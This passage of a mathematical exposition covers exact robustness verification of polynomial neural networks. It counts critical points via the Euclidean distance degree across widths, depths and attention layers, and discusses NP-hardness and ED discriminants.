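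where σ₁, …, σₙ are the eigenvalues of A. Dividing gives each xᵢ as a function of λ, and substituting these into B(x) = 0 leaves one equation in one unknown. Alexandr and colleagues derive it as a step towards counting the critical points of quadratic boundaries.

After clearing denominators, the equation becomes a polynomial equation of degree at most 2n. With eight inputs it has at most 16 roots, compared with Bézout's bound of 512 for the original system. A standard eigenvalue routine and a one-variable root finder can solve it without homotopy continuation. The same holds for learned quadratic activations and bilinear layers, as long as there is only one such layer. With a cubic activation or a second squaring layer, the gradient is no longer linear in x, so the system remains nonlinear after fixing λ.

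Geometry texts use the same reduction. A general quadratic surface in three dimensions leads to an equation of degree 6, but equal eigenvalues share a denominator, which lowers the degree. *A geometrical approach to determine the proximity of a point* (2025) therefore needs only a quartic for spheroids and hyperboloids with an axis of symmetry.

When none of the eigenvalues is zero, the equation has a tidier form. Let m be the centre of the boundary, the point where ∇B = 0, and let ηᵢ be the rotated coordinates of ξ − m. Then

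E(λ) = Σᵢ σᵢηᵢ² / (1 − 2σᵢλ)² + B(m) = 0.

In the example, the eigenvalues are 8.090 and −3.090, the centre is (−0.4, 0.2) and B(m) = −1. In terms of μ, the equation is

15.326/(1 − 1.618μ)² − 0.326/(1 + 0.618μ)² = 1.

The product of 1 − 1.618μ and 1 + 0.618μ is 1 − μ − μ², up to rounding, so clearing the denominators gives the same quartic as before.

We don't need all the roots to find the margin. Look only at values of λ for which every factor 1 − 2σᵢλ is positive, and define

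L(x) = ½ Σ(xᵢ − ξᵢ)² − λB(x).

The second derivatives of L form the matrix I − 2λA, whose eigenvalues are these factors. L is therefore bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, where x − ξ = λ∇B(x). If λ is also a root of E, this point lies on the boundary. B is zero everywhere on the boundary, so L equals half the squared distance from ξ there, and no boundary point can be nearer to ξ than the lowest point of L.

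This range of λ contains at most one root, because the derivative of E, 4Σσᵢ²ηᵢ²/(1 − 2σᵢλ)³, is positive there. Repeatedly halving the interval will find it. In the example the range is −1.618 < μ < 0.618, which contains −0.885 and excludes 2.990. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (2021) proves a similar result for the set ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² = 2, where u and v are vectors. There, the multiplier of the nearest point is a quartic's only root between −1 and 1.

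The reduction has one trap, which is the division by 1 − 2σᵢλ. Take the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 from the first section and move the test point onto its long axis, to ξ = (1, 0). The conditions are

(1 + 2λ)x₁ = 1 and (1 + 8λ)x₂ = 0.

The second equation holds when x₂ = 0 or λ = −1/8. If x₂ = 0, the candidates are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the nearer one is at distance 1. If λ = −1/8, then x₁ = 4/3, the ellipse gives x₂ = ±0.745, and both points are at distance 0.816, which is the true margin. Dividing the second equation by 1 + 8λ loses these two points, so a verifier that did this would wrongly certify a radius of 0.9.

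*Projecting onto rectangular hyperbolic paraboloids in Hilbert space* (2022) treats such cases separately for the same reason. An equation such as (1 + λ)u = 0 has two ways to hold, and each needs its own calculation. *Metric Problems for Quadrics in Multidimensional Space* (2012) also attaches a condition to its method, which finds the squared distance from an ellipsoid to a linear surface as the smallest positive zero of a single equation. The result holds only if that zero is not a repeated one. Generic test points avoid the trap, but an input on an axis of symmetry is easy to pick by accident, the origin being the obvious example. An implementation should therefore test each value λ = 1/(2σᵢ) separately. (The critical system itself is not at fault here, since it contains the missing points.)

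### Other norms

Alexandr and colleagues work with Euclidean distance and leave other metrics as an open direction. The proof that third classes can be ignored works for every norm, because it uses only the fact that a point partway along the segment from ξ is closer to ξ than the far end is. The perpendicularity condition, however, is specific to Euclidean distance.

The easiest change is to weight the coordinates, which makes sense when the inputs have different units. If a change in xᵢ should count sᵢ times, we can replace xᵢ with yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ and divide the matching first-layer weights by sᵢ. The result is an ordinary network with a Euclidean margin.

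Norms built from a higher even power also keep the equations polynomial. For the fourth power, the distance is the fourth root of Σ(xᵢ − ξᵢ)⁴, and the condition at a critical point becomes (xᵢ − ξᵢ)³ = λ ∂B/∂xᵢ, with a constant absorbed into λ. The system still has n + 1 equations, but of higher degree. Bézout's bound for the worked example rises from 8 to 18, and the counting formulas for Euclidean distance no longer apply.

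A limit on each coordinate changes the problem more, because the distance is now the largest of the differences |xᵢ − ξᵢ|, which is not a smooth function. The nearest boundary point is where a cube growing around ξ first touches the boundary. At that point, each coordinate is at its upper limit ξᵢ + r, at its lower limit ξᵢ − r, or strictly between the two. A coordinate strictly between its limits is free to move slightly without changing the size of the cube, so the partial derivative of B with respect to it must be zero. Each pattern of upper, lower and free coordinates gives a separate polynomial system in r and the free coordinates. There are 3ⁿ − 1 patterns, because at least one coordinate must be at a limit.

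With two inputs this is manageable. For the worked example, the lower left corner of the square is (1 − r, −r), and setting B to zero there gives

7r² − 26r + 14 = 0,

whose smaller root is r = 0.653. The upper left corner first meets the boundary at r = 0.918, and the left edge has a critical point at r = 1.054. The remaining patterns give no solution with positive r. The margin in this norm is therefore 0.653, and the square touches the boundary at (0.347, −0.653), some way from the Euclidean nearest point. With eight inputs there are 6,560 patterns for each rival, and with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit the number is hopeless. The branch-and-bound verifier of Abad Rocamora and colleagues handles this norm directly.

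A Euclidean margin γ also gives a lower bound on the margin for the cube. The corners of a cube with half-width r are at distance r√n from its centre, so the prediction holds throughout the cube whenever r is below γ/√n. In the example, this bound is 0.637, close to the true value of 0.653. With 784 inputs, the bound is γ/28, which can be far below the true value.

Ignoring restrictions on valid inputs can make the computed margin too small but never too large, because the search then includes more perturbations than an attacker could use. Pixel values, for instance, must lie between 0 and 1, and Brau and colleagues point out that image files also store them as a limited number of grey levels. The nearest boundary point may violate both restrictions.

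## Counting the solutions: how cost grows with width, degree and depth

An exact solver has to find every solution of the critical system, so the amount of computation it needs depends largely on how many solutions there are. This count is the Euclidean distance (ED) degree introduced in the first section, which is the number of complex critical points for a generic test point, excluding points where the surface is not smooth. Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013) developed the general theory of the ED degree in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* and proved that it is finite.

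The ED degree also measures how complicated a formula for the nearest point has to be. Eliminating all unknowns but one from the critical system leaves a single polynomial equation, whose degree is generically the ED degree. A flat boundary has ED degree 1, so ordinary arithmetic gives the nearest point. The worked example in the previous section has ED degree 4 and led to a quartic.

A solver that follows one path to each critical point needs at least as many paths as the ED degree, and often more, depending on its start system. Each step along a path involves solving n + 1 linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, describe the ED degree as a good indicator of how long an exact solution takes.

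### The count for a generic surface

Draisma and colleagues prove that a surface of degree D in n dimensions has ED degree at most

D · [1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹],

and that generic polynomials of degree D attain this bound. With two inputs, we can check the formula by hand. The vectors x − ξ and ∇B are parallel exactly when

(x₁ − ξ₁) ∂B/∂x₂ − (x₂ − ξ₂) ∂B/∂x₁ = 0.

This equation has degree D, and so does B = 0. Bézout's bound for the pair is D², which matches the formula's D · [1 + (D − 1)] = D². With more inputs, each term D(D − 1)ⁱ is the number of boundary points that satisfy i linear conditions on the gradient, each of degree D − 1 in x, and n − 1 − i linear conditions on x itself.

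Special polynomials can have far fewer critical points than the bound allows. For the surface x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ = 0, Draisma and colleagues compute an ED degree of 23, while the bound is 5 · (1 + 4 + 16) = 105.

The count can also depend on the units of each coordinate. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (2026) therefore distinguishes the ED degree for ordinary distance from the ED degree for a distance with generic coordinate weights. In an example from Draisma and colleagues, multiplying two of the four coordinates by √3 lowers the ED degree of a surface from 7 to 3. The choice of units makes no difference for a network with generic weights, because rescaling the inputs produces another such network.

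Their bound also covers the intersection of several surfaces, so we can use it to estimate how much work we save by dropping the third classes. With one squaring layer, c boundaries intersect in a set of ED degree at most 2ᶜ · n!/(c!(n − c)!). The full conditions for one rival also include the points where any selection of third classes joins the tie. For eight inputs and ten classes, summing the bounds over all selections gives at most 332,688 critical points per rival, whereas the reduced system has 16.

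### One hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, activation tᵈ and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues derive the ED degree

d · [1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹], where m = min(n, h).

The formula is the one for a generic surface of degree d, except that m replaces the number of inputs.

Suppose first that the layer has fewer units than inputs. The hidden units depend on x only through the h products wⱼ·x, so moving x in a direction perpendicular to all the weight vectors wⱼ does not change their outputs. There are n − h such directions, and the boundary extends unchanged along each of them. If we rotate the coordinates so that these directions become axes, the nearest boundary point has the same coordinates as ξ along those axes, which leaves a distance problem in h dimensions. With a single hidden unit, for example, the boundary consists of d parallel hyperplanes, most of them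 not real. Each has one critical point, so there are d in total, which matches the formula.

If h is at least n, the proof takes a different route. The generic surface gives an upper bound. Moreover, special weights can only lower the ED degree, never raise it above its generic value, so one network that attains the bound is enough to prove the formula. Let n of the hidden units compute x₁ᵈ, …, xₙᵈ and switch off the rest. The boundary is then

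α₁x₁ᵈ + … + αₙxₙᵈ = C,

which has the full number of critical points for generic αᵢ and C. Alexandr and colleagues give this argument for deep networks, and it covers one layer as a special case. Their separate proof for one layer treats the boundary as if it always had this form. A general linear change of coordinates can bring n powers into this form, but it also changes distances, so the argument with a single example is the safer one.

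They conclude that exact verification becomes exponentially harder as a layer gets wider, even if the number of inputs stays the same. Their own formula does not support this as stated. If n is fixed, the count stops growing once h reaches n. If h is fixed, it stops growing once n reaches h. With squaring, the sum has m terms equal to 1, so the count is 2m and never grows exponentially. For d ≥ 3, the sum is

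d · [(d − 1)ᵐ − 1] / (d − 2),

which is exponential in m. With a cubic activation, each new hidden unit roughly doubles the count until there are as many units as inputs.

| Inputs n | Hidden units h | m | Critical points, d = 2 | Critical points, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 189 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 765 |
| 784 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 3,069 |
| 784 | 784 or more | 784 | 1,568 | about 3 × 10²³⁶ |

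These counts are for one rival class. A ten-class problem has nine rivals, so a network with 784 inputs and ten cubic units has 27,621 critical points in all.

The third row shows that a large input does not by itself make verification hard. A network with 784 inputs and ten cubic units is no harder to verify than one with ten inputs if the solver first removes the irrelevant directions. It does this by choosing perpendicular axes that span the weight vectors, expressing ξ in those coordinates and discarding the remaining ones. The margin stays the same, and the system shrinks from 785 equations to 11. Bézout's bound falls from 3⁷⁸⁵ to 3¹¹, or 177,147. Even for eight inputs and six cubic units, the bound drops from 19,683 to 2,187.

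Widening a layer beyond n units makes the network and its derivatives slightly slower to evaluate. Adding hidden units to a layer that already has at least n therefore makes an exactly verifiable network more expressive with the least extra computation. Raising the degree requires much more computation. For eight inputs and a wide layer, the number of solutions rises from 16 at degree 2 to 765 at degree 3, 13,120 at degree 4 and 109,225 at degree 5.

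### Several hidden layers

When every hidden layer has at least n units, Alexandr and colleagues show that the boundary has as many critical points as a generic surface of its total degree D = dˢ:

D · [1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹].

The proof again uses a single example. Each layer passes on n separate powers, so the last layer holds x₁ᴰ, …, xₙᴰ, and the boundary is where a weighted sum of these powers equals a constant. For eight inputs, the formula gives the following counts.

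| Hidden layers, each at least 8 wide | D | Critical points per rival |
|---|---|---|
| one squaring | 2 | 16 |
| one cubic | 3 | 765 |
| two squaring | 4 | 13,120 |
| three squaring | 8 | 7,686,400 |
| two cubic | 9 | 21,570,705 |
| three cubic | 27 | about 2.3 × 10¹¹ |

The count here depends only on n and D, so two layers of squaring give the same count as one layer with activation t⁴. For large D, the count is close to Dⁿ = dˢⁿ, so doubling the number of layers roughly squares the count.

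Narrow layers lower the count. The extreme case is a network whose first hidden layer has at least n units and whose later hidden layers have one unit each. Its ED degree is

D · [1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹],

with d instead of D inside the brackets. To see why, let P(x) be the number that the first layer passes on. The remaining layers compute a polynomial G of that single number, with degree dˢ⁻¹, so the boundary is the set where G(P(x)) equals some constant. The equation G(t) = constant has dˢ⁻¹ solutions. For each solution t, the points with P(x) = t form a surface of degree d like the boundary of a network with one hidden layer. Adding up the critical points of these surfaces gives the formula. With two inputs and three squaring layers of widths 2, 1 and 1, there are 16 critical points, compared with 64 for a generic curve of degree 8.

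The actual work is even smaller because a solver can skip every surface with a non-real t. Such a surface contains no real inputs, since P(x) is real whenever x is real. If the later activations are cubic, only one t is real, because a real number has only one real cube root. The search then reduces to the problem for a single cubic layer, whatever the depth. This also shows the drawback of a bottleneck, which is that the extra layers add almost nothing to the shapes the boundary can take.

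The general problem between these extremes is open. Alexandr and colleagues computed individual cases numerically. The table lists each result between a lower bound, given by the formula for width-one bottlenecks, and an upper bound, given by the formula for wide networks.

| Inputs | Hidden widths | d | D | Lower bound | Computed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
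| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 9 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

In another computed example, a cubic network with three inputs and hidden widths 2 and 3 has 81 critical points. This matches the cylinder argument. A first layer of width 2 leaves only two input directions that affect the output, and both hidden layers are wide enough for two inputs, so the count is 9² = 81. With widths 3 and 2 instead, the network has 333 critical points, so narrowing the first layer reduces the count more than narrowing the second.

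Alexandr and colleagues say the counts are low because a narrow network can represent only a thin subset of all polynomials of degree D. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the surface α₁x₁ᴰ + … + αₙxₙᴰ = C has only n + 1 coefficients and still attains the full count.

A better explanation comes from the shape of the boundary far from the origin, where only the highest-degree terms matter. These terms have the form α₁p₁ᵈ + α₂p₂ᵈ + …, with one polynomial pⱼ of degree D/d for each unit in the last hidden layer. If that layer has n or more units, the polynomials generically have no common zero except the origin. If it has n − 1 units, they vanish together along (D/d)ⁿ⁻¹ complex directions. In each of these directions, the surface is singular at infinity and loses some of the critical points that a generic surface would have. A local calculation gives a loss of D(d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ critical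 points per direction.

For three inputs, widths 3 and 2, and squaring, there are 4 directions with a loss of 4 each, so the count is 52 − 16 = 36. For the cubic network of the same shape, there are 9 directions with a loss of 36 each, so the count is 657 − 324 = 333. The correction also reproduces the 128 and the 328 in the table. Alexandr and colleagues do not state this correction, and agreement with four computed values does not prove it. It also does not cover the other three rows, where the last layer is even narrower or an earlier layer is also narrow.

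### Attention layers

Alexandr and colleagues also studied lightning self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layer in transformers. The input is a matrix X with t columns, one for each token (a word fragment or other element of a sequence), and each token is a vector of e numbers. The layer computes

V X (Xᵀ A X).

The t × t matrix XᵀAX holds a score for each pair of tokens, and multiplying by it mixes the columns of VX. Ordinary attention first applies a softmax, which is not a polynomial, to the scores. Without the softmax, every output is a cubic polynomial in the n = te inputs. A final linear layer turns the outputs into two class scores.

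The largest counts they found, each for random weights, are all below that of a generic cubic surface.

| Inputs n | Tokens × numbers per token | Largest count | Generic cubic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 39 | 45 | 87% |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 143 | 189 | 76% |
| 8 | 2 × 4 | 479 | 765 | 63% |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 895 | 1,533 | 58% |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 1,155 | 3,069 | 38% |

The ratio falls as the input grows, but ten inputs are too few to establish a trend. The figures come from a numerical search that stops when it no longer finds new solutions, so a count could in principle be too low. Alexandr and colleagues consider the generic cubic a coarse standard of comparison, because a polynomial from an attention layer contains only some of the possible terms. The missing linear and quadratic terms do not explain the gap, because the surface α₁x₁³ + … + αₙxₙ³ = C also lacks them and has the full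 count.

Two ranks have a strong effect. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) The score difference is a constant plus the trace, or diagonal sum, of

M X Xᵀ A X,

where the t × e matrix M combines V with the weights of the final layer. The rank of M is at most the number of rows of V. With two tokens of five numbers each and a single row in V, raising the rank of A from 1 to 5 increases the count from 20 to 88, 183, 239 and 255. With two rows, the counts for ranks 1 to 4 are 56, 481, 1,034 and 1,144. A third row makes no difference for two tokens, because a matrix with two rows cannot have rank 3.

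If both matrices have rank 1, the score difference depends on at most 2t + 1 linear combinations of the inputs. This is another case of the cylinder effect, so the count stays constant as tokens get longer. In the experiments, the count is 12 for one token at every length tested, and 20 for two tokens at lengths 3, 4 and 5.

Symmetry can also keep the number of critical points from growing with the number of tokens. When each token is a single number, the boundary has the form (c·x)‖x‖² = constant, which is symmetric around the direction c. All the critical points then lie in the plane that contains the origin, c and ξ. There are 7 critical points for two tokens and still 7 for ten.

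The number of critical points also depends on the shape of the input, and tends to grow faster with the length of the tokens than with how many there are. When V has two rows and A has rank 2, an input of five tokens with two numbers each gives 117 critical points, while two tokens with five numbers each give 481. Low-rank attention on short tokens is therefore the easiest kind to verify exactly. These results are for a single layer, and a second layer of the same kind would raise the degree from 3 to 9.

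### How many critical points are real

Only the real critical points are candidates for the nearest input, and there are usually far fewer of them. Their number depends on the weights and the test point, so Alexandr and colleagues computed an average. They considered a network with one hidden layer and independent, normally distributed weights, and let its width go to infinity. The score difference then becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The Kac–Rice formula expresses the average number of zeros of such a function as an integral.

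With one input, the boundary is just a set of numbers, and every one of them is a critical point. The average number of real ones is exactly

d / √(2d − 1).

The average number of real points on the boundary is 1.15 for a squaring activation and 1.34 for a cubic one. It grows roughly as √(d/2), where d is the degree, and is only about 7.1 at degree 100, where the boundary has 100 complex points. On average, half of the real points lie between −1 and 1. A simulation with 20,000 hidden units and 1,000 random networks agreed with the formula.

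For n inputs, they prove only that the average is at most a constant times dⁿᐟ². The complex count grows like dⁿ. The constant depends on n and on the test point, and they do not give its value. The bound therefore limits how fast the average grows with degree for a fixed number of inputs, but it gives no figure for a cubic network with eight inputs. The average may also grow more slowly than dⁿᐟ². Both results are for networks with random weights, and training may raise or lower the count.

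A solver can't use the small number of real solutions to shorten its search. Suppose it takes the equation t² = a from the first section and moves a from −1 to 1, so that both solutions start non-real and end real. If a stays real, the solutions merge at a = 0 and the solver can no longer distinguish them, so it has to move a through complex numbers. The solutions are then complex along the way, and nothing at the start shows which paths will end at a real point. The solver therefore has to follow every path before it can discard the non-real endpoints, a final step that takes almost no time.

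### Worst-case hardness

The ED degree measures the computation needed to find every critical point. Complexity theory addresses the broader question of whether any algorithm can be fast on every network.

For ReLU networks, the standard formulation is the reachability problem, the problem of deciding whether a network maps any input from a given set into a given output set, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. Checking robustness within a cube is a problem of this type. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proof that the problem is NP-complete, and identifies the number of ReLU units as the source of the hardness. The problem is hard even when weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks that contain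 only ReLU units, and shows that the problem stays in NP for every piecewise linear activation. It is in NP because, once the state of every unit is given, only linear inequalities remain to check.

In a polynomial network with one hidden layer, the number of units limits the number of critical points, just as it limits the number of activation patterns in a ReLU network, however many inputs there are. Ten ReLU units have up to 1,024 patterns, ten cubic units lead to 3,069 critical points, and ten squaring units lead to 20. The work required for each pattern or critical point differs among the three.

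Polynomial networks are also hard to verify in the worst case, and two layers of squaring suffice to show it. The partition problem asks whether we can split a list of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums. This is the same as asking whether there are signs xᵢ = ±1 with a·x = 0, and it is NP-complete. Now consider a network with the score difference

B(x) = Σ(xᵢ² − 1)² + (a·x)² − δ,

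where δ is a positive number smaller than 1/(1 + Σ|aᵢ|)². The first layer can supply each xᵢ², and also a·x, which equals ((a·x + 1)² − (a·x − 1)²)/4. The second layer squares the results.

At the test point ξ = 0, B is positive. If the list has an equal split, B equals −δ at the corresponding vector of signs, at distance √n from ξ, so the margin is less than √n. If the list has no equal split, B never reaches zero, so there is no boundary and the margin is infinite. This is because B can be small only if every xᵢ is close to 1 or −1 and a·x is close to 0, but for whole numbers without an equal split, |a·x| is at least 1 at every vector of signs. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network is robust at radius √n could therefore also solve the partition problem quickly.

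One cubic layer is also enough to make the problem NP-hard. Such a layer can represent any homogeneous cubic polynomial, and Nesterov showed in 2003 that maximizing these polynomials on the unit sphere is NP-hard.

For a single squaring layer, however, the method in the previous section finds the nearest boundary point without computing the other critical points. This is a routine calculation with 784 inputs. The ED degree is therefore a lower limit on the work only for solvers that find all the critical points, and a verifier that exploits special structure may need less. For cubic or deeper networks, NP-hardness makes it unlikely that any such shortcut works for all weights, although one may still exist for particular families of networks.

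Exact verification may be harder than the NP-complete problems. Verifying a polynomial network means deciding whether some real x satisfies B(x) ≤ 0 and Σ(xᵢ − ξᵢ)² ≤ ε². The class ∃ℝ consists of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and many researchers expect it to be larger. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists reachability as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations and credits the result to a 2023 paper by Wurm.

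The outputs of one squaring layer can be any quadratic polynomials. Asking whether they can all be zero at once therefore means asking whether a system of quadratic equations has a real solution, which is a standard ∃ℝ-complete problem. This reachability question constrains many outputs at once, whereas a robustness check compares two scores at a time. The same layer can therefore be hard to analyse for reachability but easy to verify for robustness.

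## Inputs and weights for which the count changes

The formulas in the previous section give the number of complex critical points for generic test points and weights. For a fixed architecture, moving the test point can change how many of these critical points are real, and at special positions some of them coincide. Changing the weights can lower the ED degree, which reduces the number of complex critical points for almost every test point.

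### Test points where critical points merge

The ED discriminant of a decision boundary is the set of test points for which two or more critical points coincide. The critical system has real coefficients, so its non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs. Two real solutions can become non-real only by first coinciding, as the solutions of t² = a do at a = 0. The discriminant therefore divides the input space into regions, and the number of real critical points is constant within each region.

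Geometers have long studied this set under the names evolute and caustic. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) uses it to study linear networks, where the surface consists of all matrices of at most a given rank. The discriminant of this surface contains the matrices with two equal singular values.

For the hyperbola in the worked example, Alexandr and colleagues find that the discriminant is the zero set of a polynomial of degree 6 in the coordinates of the test point, with 27 terms. On the horizontal axis, where ξ = (s, 0), the polynomial is

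27s⁶ + 54s⁵ − 126s⁴ − 334s³ − 132s² − 12s − 152,

which is zero at s = −2 and s ≈ 2.43. Between these values there are two real critical points, as we found for ξ = (1, 0), and outside them there are four.

The discriminant consists of two curves, one for each branch of the hyperbola. Each curve forms a wedge that widens outwards from a sharp corner on the hyperbola's axis, 1.27 from the centre. For a test point inside one of these wedges, the distance has three critical points on the corresponding branch (two local minima with a local maximum between them) and a fourth on the other branch.

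At (−2, 0), the equation for the scaled multiplier μ = 10λ factors as

(μ + 2)²(μ² − 2μ − 5) = 0.

| μ | Critical point | Distance from (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.449 | (−0.832, −0.374) | 1.226 |
| −2, twice | (−0.800, 0.400) | 1.265 |
| 3.449 | (−0.048, 0.214) | 1.964 |

If the test point moves left, the double point splits into a local minimum and a local maximum. If it moves right, the two solutions become a conjugate pair. Neither change affects the margin, which comes from the first row.

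The nearest boundary point is typically not one of the critical points that merge. When a local minimum merges with one neighbouring critical point, the distance decreases in some direction from the merged point, so that point is not a minimum. The nearest boundary point can be one of the merging points only if at least three critical points merge at once. For the hyperbola, this happens only when the test point is at one of the two sharp corners.

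The nearest point can also switch from one critical point to another when both are equally far from the input. The switch doesn't change the number of critical points or make the margin jump. Such switches are the main kind of change in a ReLU network, because each flat piece of the boundary has only one critical point, which has no other on that piece to merge with.

### Computing the discriminant

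Alexandr and colleagues compute the discriminant symbolically. Their algorithm treats the coordinates of ξ as unknowns, starts from the critical system, and forms the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the n + 1 equations with respect to x and λ. Each critical point moves smoothly with ξ where the determinant of this matrix is non-zero, but critical points can merge where it is zero, so the algorithm adds the equation "determinant = 0" to the system. It removes solutions that arise only from singular points of the boundary, then eliminates x and λ, which leaves a condition on ξ alone. For the equation t² = a, the same procedure adds the derivative condition 2t = 0, eliminates t, and returns a = 0.

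With one squaring layer, we can do most of this by hand. The critical system reduces to one equation E(λ) = 0, and two solutions merge when the derivative of E is zero as well. For the hyperbola, eliminating λ from these two equations gives

(0.352|p|)^(2/3) − (0.569|q|)^(2/3) = 0.585,

where p and q are the coordinates of the test point along the hyperbola's two axes, measured from its centre. Clearing the fractional powers produces a polynomial of degree 6. Setting q = 0 gives the corners at |p| = 1.27.

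The symbolic method quickly becomes impractical. According to a nineteenth-century formula of George Salmon, a general plane curve of degree D has a discriminant of degree 3D(D − 1). The discriminant's degree is 6 for a conic, 18 for a cubic and 216 for a curve of degree 9, which two cubic layers produce. A polynomial of degree 216 in two variables can have 23,653 coefficients, and a realistic network has more than two inputs.

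Elimination is already infeasible for the attention layers that Alexandr and colleagues study, so they map the regions numerically. They take an input of two tokens with two numbers each, a matrix V with one row and a matrix A of rank 1. For their randomly chosen weights, a generic test point has 17 complex critical points. The number of real ones must be odd, because the non-real ones come in pairs. They sample 15,000 test points in a window of a plane through the four-dimensional input space. For each one, they follow all 17 solutions from a test point where they are known, and count how many are real.

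The three 6-by-6 windows shown contain regions with different odd numbers of real critical points. One was placed away from the origin to include a region with nine critical points. The samples are about 0.05 apart on average, so the maps can miss narrower regions. The maps also cover only one draw of the weights and don't show how common each count is for trained attention layers.

Knowing the regions could save computation. Rydell and Horobet (2025) point out in *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants* that a solver moving between test points in the same region needs to follow only the real solutions. In the regions shown for the attention example, it would follow at most nine paths instead of 17. However, this requires checking that the solver's route does not cross the discriminant, which is difficult when nobody can compute the discriminant exactly.

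### Why nearby test points are delicate

Merging solutions are very sensitive to the position of the test point. Near (−2, 0), the distance between the two merging critical points grows with the square root of the distance the test point moves. A move of 0.0001 to the left separates them by about 0.01, and a move of 10⁻¹² separates them by about 10⁻⁶.

A numerical solver is unreliable here for two reasons. First, the Jacobian is nearly singular, so rounding errors cause large errors in the computed solutions, and the solver may find one of the two solutions twice and miss the other. Second, the solver classifies solutions as real if their imaginary parts are below some tolerance. After a move of 10⁻¹² to the right, the merging solutions are non-real, but their imaginary parts are only about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with a larger tolerance would count them as real.

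At exactly (−2, 0), a correct solver finds three distinct critical points, although the ED degree is four. A solver that has lost a solution may also report three, so the count alone does not show whether a solution is missing.

We can often avoid the problem by moving the test point slightly. If ξ′ is at distance δ from ξ and has margin γ′ > δ, then by the triangle inequality the margin at ξ is at least γ′ − δ. Moving from (−2, 0) to (−2.001, 0) splits the double point into two real points about 0.03 apart, and gives a certified radius at most 0.002 below the exact margin.

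The same remedy helps when a test point has infinitely many critical points, as the centre of a circle does. Among irreducible plane curves with real points, only circles have such test points. In three dimensions, such points also occur on the axis of a surface of revolution. Rydell and Horobet prove that all the critical points lie on finitely many spheres around the test point, so there are only finitely many distances to compare. However, homotopy continuation is only guaranteed to find isolated solutions, so it could miss an entire circle of nearest points.

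Critical points can also disappear without merging, by running into a singular point of the boundary or by going to infinity. *The Data Singular and the Data Isotropic Loci for Affine Cones* (Horobeţ, 2015) studies the first case separately from the discriminant. *A Morse theoretic approach to non-isolated singularities and applications to optimization* (2020) tracks critical points numerically as a test point approaches a special position. In one of its examples, three of the four critical points approach the x-axis and the fourth goes to infinity.

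Joița, Siersma and Tibăr (2024) show in *Euclidean distance discriminants and Morse attractors* that, for plane curves, the test points that lose a critical point to infinity lie on finitely many complex lines. Each line contains only one real point, so this affects only finitely many real test points. When critical points are lost to singular points of the curve instead, whole real lines of test points can be affected. Boundaries with singular points arise from particular choices of the weights.

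### Weights that lower the ED degree

The parameter discriminant is the set of weights for which the ED degree falls below its generic value. Alexandr and colleagues describe it completely for networks with one squaring layer, whose boundaries have the form

B(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + q = 0.

Let r be the number of distinct non-zero eigenvalues of A. Let M be the larger symmetric matrix formed by adding b/2 to A as an extra row and column, with q in the corner. The ED degree then depends on r and on the ranks of the two matrices:

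- 2r + 1 if rank M = rank A + 2
- 2r if rank M = rank A + 1
- 2r − 2 if rank M = rank A.

The proof uses the single equation E(λ) = 0. The common denominator of E has a factor (1 − 2σλ)² for each distinct non-zero eigenvalue σ, so its degree is 2r. Multiplying by this denominator leaves a polynomial whose degree depends on how E behaves for large λ. Usually E approaches a non-zero constant, and the polynomial also has degree 2r. If the boundary is linear along some direction in which A vanishes, as a parabola is along its axis, E grows in proportion to λ and the polynomial has one more root. In the third case, E decays like 1/λ² and the polynomial has two fewer roots than usual.

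| Boundary | Example | Rank A | Rank M | r | ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Hyperbola | x₁² − 4x₂² = 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Parabola | x₂ = x₁² | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Circle | x₁² + x₂² = 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two crossing lines | x₁x₂ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The theorem's one exception is a boundary such as x₁² = 0, for which the formula gives 0 critical points although the line x₁ = 0 has one. This rarely matters for verification, because x₁² never changes sign, so the prediction is the same on both sides of the line.

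With n inputs and at least n hidden units, the generic ED degree is 2n. It is lower exactly when A is singular, M is singular or A has a repeated eigenvalue. Each of the first two conditions is a single equation, so it holds on a set one dimension smaller than the space of conics. With two inputs, a repeated eigenvalue makes the conic a circle. This requires two equations (equal coefficients of x₁² and x₂², and no x₁x₂ term), so circles are rarer still. Ordinary training has essentially no chance of satisfying any of these conditions exactly, unless the network's design enforces them.

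If the layer has fewer units than inputs, A is singular for all weights. The theorem is then more useful after the solver has discarded the irrelevant input directions and replaced n with h.

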